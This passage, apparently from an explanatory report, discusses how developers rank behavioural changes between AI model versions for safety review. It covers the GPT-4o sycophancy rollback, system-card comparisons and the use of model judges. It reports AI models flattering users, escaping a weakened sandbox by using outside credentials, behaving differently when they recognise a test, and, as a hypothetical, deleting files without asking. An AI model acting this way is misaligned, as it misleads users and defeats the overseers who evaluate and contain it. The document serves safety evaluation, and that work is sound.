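| Alive | 8 | 43% | 13% | 7% | 0 |
| Users | 10 | 65% | 19% | 2% | 1 |

The two failures were in zsh, a command-line shell, and LevelDB, a database. The researchers repeated the work on SQLite, a database whose tests cover more than 98 per cent of its code, and found one more failure. It came from a bug that a fuzzer had found, and it affected SQLite's test code, not the database itself.

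The amount of code a bug changed was a poor guide to the damage it did. One fuzzer-found bug altered 4,997 functions in 202 packages without causing a single test failure, while the bug behind the zsh failure altered 639. The severity labels in LLVM's bug tracker were no better. The four bugs labelled "release blocker" changed the machine code in 0.8 per cent of builds, against 6 per cent for "normal" bugs and 3 per cent for "enhancement", the lowest label. None of the release blockers caused a test failure, and the bug behind the SQLite failure was an "enhancement". The researchers acknowledge that four release blockers are a small sample, but conclude that severity labels seem to predict impact badly.

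Marcozzi and colleagues conclude that wrong-code bugs in a mature compiler seldom harm real applications, and that fuzzer-found bugs matter at least as much as those users report. The first conclusion depends heavily on the packages' tests, which ran a median of 47 per cent of the code in the 39 packages where the researchers could measure this. The study also left out security, and other researchers had already built a proof-of-concept backdoor, a hidden way into a program, using an LLVM bug that changed none of the 309 packages. A flaw that ordinary programs never trigger can still be dangerous if someone triggers it on purpose, and the same is true of a language model, since some users search for prompts that get round its refusals.

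### Four things to rank by

A reviewer can ask how much harm the behaviour would do and how often it would occur in real use. The share of test prompts that trigger the behaviour doesn't measure its frequency in real use. If 1 per cent of the test prompts concern dangerous chemicals but only one real request in 10,000 does, the test overstates that frequency a hundredfold. For behaviour that attackers look for, the attackers' success rate is more useful.

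Another criterion is whether the developer intended the change. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the safety filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests in early testing than those on Fable 5.1, and Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust. Comparing the two versions would show that the new one answers more cybersecurity questions. If the developer wanted that, the item can move down the list, but it should stay on it because the developer may still have wanted to block a few of the newly answered requests. Seeding the ranking with intended changes, as Chen's group did with known bugs, also risks hiding such requests.

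The last criterion is whether the change contradicts the developer's *safety argument*, the claims that support its conclusion that a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) numbers its claims, so a reviewer can compare each change with them. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act unnoticed. Claim 3.1 is that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone undetected, based on experience with earlier Anthropic models. An unexplained difference from those models would weaken that claim even if the new behaviour looked harmless.

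Anthropic applied this method to Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser restrictions. According to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported only what had changed in the argument since the previous version. Covert capabilities had grown, which affected Claim 1, and two narrower claims were weaker, but Anthropic judged that its conclusions still held. thezvi likes the format but fears that Anthropic will dismiss each small change until the argument is no longer credible. If every release makes some dangerous behaviour 20% more common, and reviewers accept each increase as minor, the behaviour will be about six times as common after ten releases. Reviewers could catch this by comparing each new version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor.

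### Four changes in two orders

Suppose the developer has confirmed four changes in version B and scores each from 0 to 3 for severity and from 0 to 3 for frequency in real use. A change gets 3 more points if nobody intended it, and another 3 if it contradicts a claim in the safety argument.

| Change in B | Severity | Frequency | Unintended | Contradicts a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses more tables | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
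| Praises users' plans too readily | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Deletes files without asking when acting as an agent | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Explains how to make a banned pesticide | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

One team cares most about how many users a change reaches, and multiplies the four columns by 2, 6, 1 and 1. Another cares most about severe harm and the safety argument, and uses weights of 4, 1, 1 and 4.

| Place | Weighted towards reach | Weighted towards harm |
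|---|---|---|
| 1 | Praise (19) | Pesticide (27) |
| 2 | Tables (18) | Deleted files (24) |
| 3 | Deleted files (16) | Praise (13) |
| 4 | Pesticide (12) | Tables (3) |

Under the second weighting, the pesticide moves from last place to first. A reviewer with time for only two items would read about praise and tables under the first weighting, and about neither under the second. Multiplying severity by frequency, as many risk assessments do, would give the pesticide a score of 0, because a coarse frequency scale rounds rare events down to 0. The tables would also score 0.

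The developer could instead put every change that contradicts a claim at the top and use the weights only to order the rest. The pesticide and the deleted files would then come first under either weighting. But this rule works only if the claims cover the right things. If nobody has made a claim about flattery, a change that makes the model flatter its users won't be put in the top group.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

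OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because of such a change. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried too hard to please users, a fault that researchers call *sycophancy*. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had tested the update on prepared datasets that measured mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked with the model in what they called "vibe checks", and a small group of users received the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. Results on the datasets were mostly good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. No test that could affect the launch measured sycophancy, and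 nobody explicitly flagged it. Some staff testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style.

OpenAI then released the update despite a few people's unease, because the numbers were favourable and users had responded well. It completed the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April. User approval was a poor measure here, since people often enjoy being agreed with. OpenAI also thinks that approval helped cause the problem, because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. Together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, these ratings may have weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

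OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to treat problems with personality, deception, hallucination and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also planned an opt-in trial phase and said it would announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. This is the company's own account, which doesn't include how many testers had doubts or how strongly they expressed them.

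A reviewer weighing the four criteria could have caught the change, because it was unintended, reached users everywhere, and broke OpenAI's Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. But someone would first have had to turn "feels slightly off" into a statement that others could test.

### What developers compare in their system cards

Companies report many changes between versions in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 5, topic by topic. These are some of the results from its summary:

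| Topic | Opus 5.5 compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Harmless answers to single requests | Slightly worse, mainly on illegal substances |
| Longer conversations | Better on biological weapons; worse on surveillance and influence operations |
| Child safety and mental health | Comparable |
| Election integrity | Slightly worse, within the margin of error |
| Political even-handedness | Slightly better |
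| Resistance to instructions planted in material the model reads | Similar or better on every reported test |

Anthropic chose these topics, many of them from its own usage policy. The summary includes regressions as well as gains, which helps a reviewer, but such a table can't show whether the model changed in a way that no topic covers.

Anthropic's automated behavioural audit is broader. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as the company's most comprehensive alignment test, and *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) gives its size as roughly 2,000 scenarios. Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure. During the audit the model can do things that nobody predicted, but the published scores cover behaviours that Anthropic defined in advance, so an unexpected one may go unreported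 unless someone reads the transcript.

Anthropic also uses more open-ended methods. For Claude Opus 4.6, it examined the model's internals with sparse autoencoders and other tools. But the summary comparisons are still mostly scores on chosen tests.

Developers often add those tests after something has gone wrong, so comparisons between versions become good at detecting problems that have already happened. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. It then added scenarios modelled on real incidents for Opus 5.5, much as OpenAI added tests for sycophancy after its failure.

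In one such comparison, Anthropic ran five model versions through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1 per cent, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

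Some of that improvement could come from models recognising the test. In a separate analysis of its audit transcripts, Anthropic looked for cases where the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share was 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, 36 for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. cheema finds the wording of these results confusing and objects that Anthropic says little about how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Until someone measures that, a reviewer can't tell how much of a better score would carry over to real use.

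Mythos 5 responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, and planned to correct it through training in later models. The prompt change protects only people who use the model with that prompt, so the regression should stay on a reviewer's list.

### Should a language model do the first sorting?

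The argument for using a model judge is mostly about volume. No person could read every transcript from a 2,000-scenario audit for each release, and a model judge applies the same instructions to the last transcript as to the first. Model judges can also be accurate on simple questions. Safety experts disagreed with DDOR's small judge on under 2 per cent of the answers they checked. Anthropic already goes beyond labelling by including a section in its *Risk Report* in which Claude reviews the company's risk assessment.

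Judging severity is much harder than recognising a refusal, which is an argument against having a model rank the changes. Model judges often disagreed with one another even about whether an answer complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Results on refusals and Model Spec compliance don't show whether a model would rank changes by severity as safety experts would. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because the models that scored findings in *Simple LLM Baselines* rated made-up facts as more interesting than dangerous advice. A judge from the same family as the model under test may also share its weaknesses.

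People can also disagree with the rubric. When some of Fable 5.2's safety scores slipped, thezvi suspected that the model was often right and the rubric wrong.

A false alarm takes the reviewer a few minutes to dismiss, but nobody notices a dangerous change that the model has filtered out. The developer can reduce this risk by asking the model narrower questions, such as "Does this change contradict Claim 1?", and by having it rank the changes without deleting any. The reviewer can then check a random sample of the low-ranked changes. Suppose the reviewer reads the top 20 of 100 changes and a random 10 of the other 80. If the model has wrongly placed eight serious changes among those 80, the sample has a 67 per cent chance of including at least one. If it has misplaced only one, the chance is one in eight.
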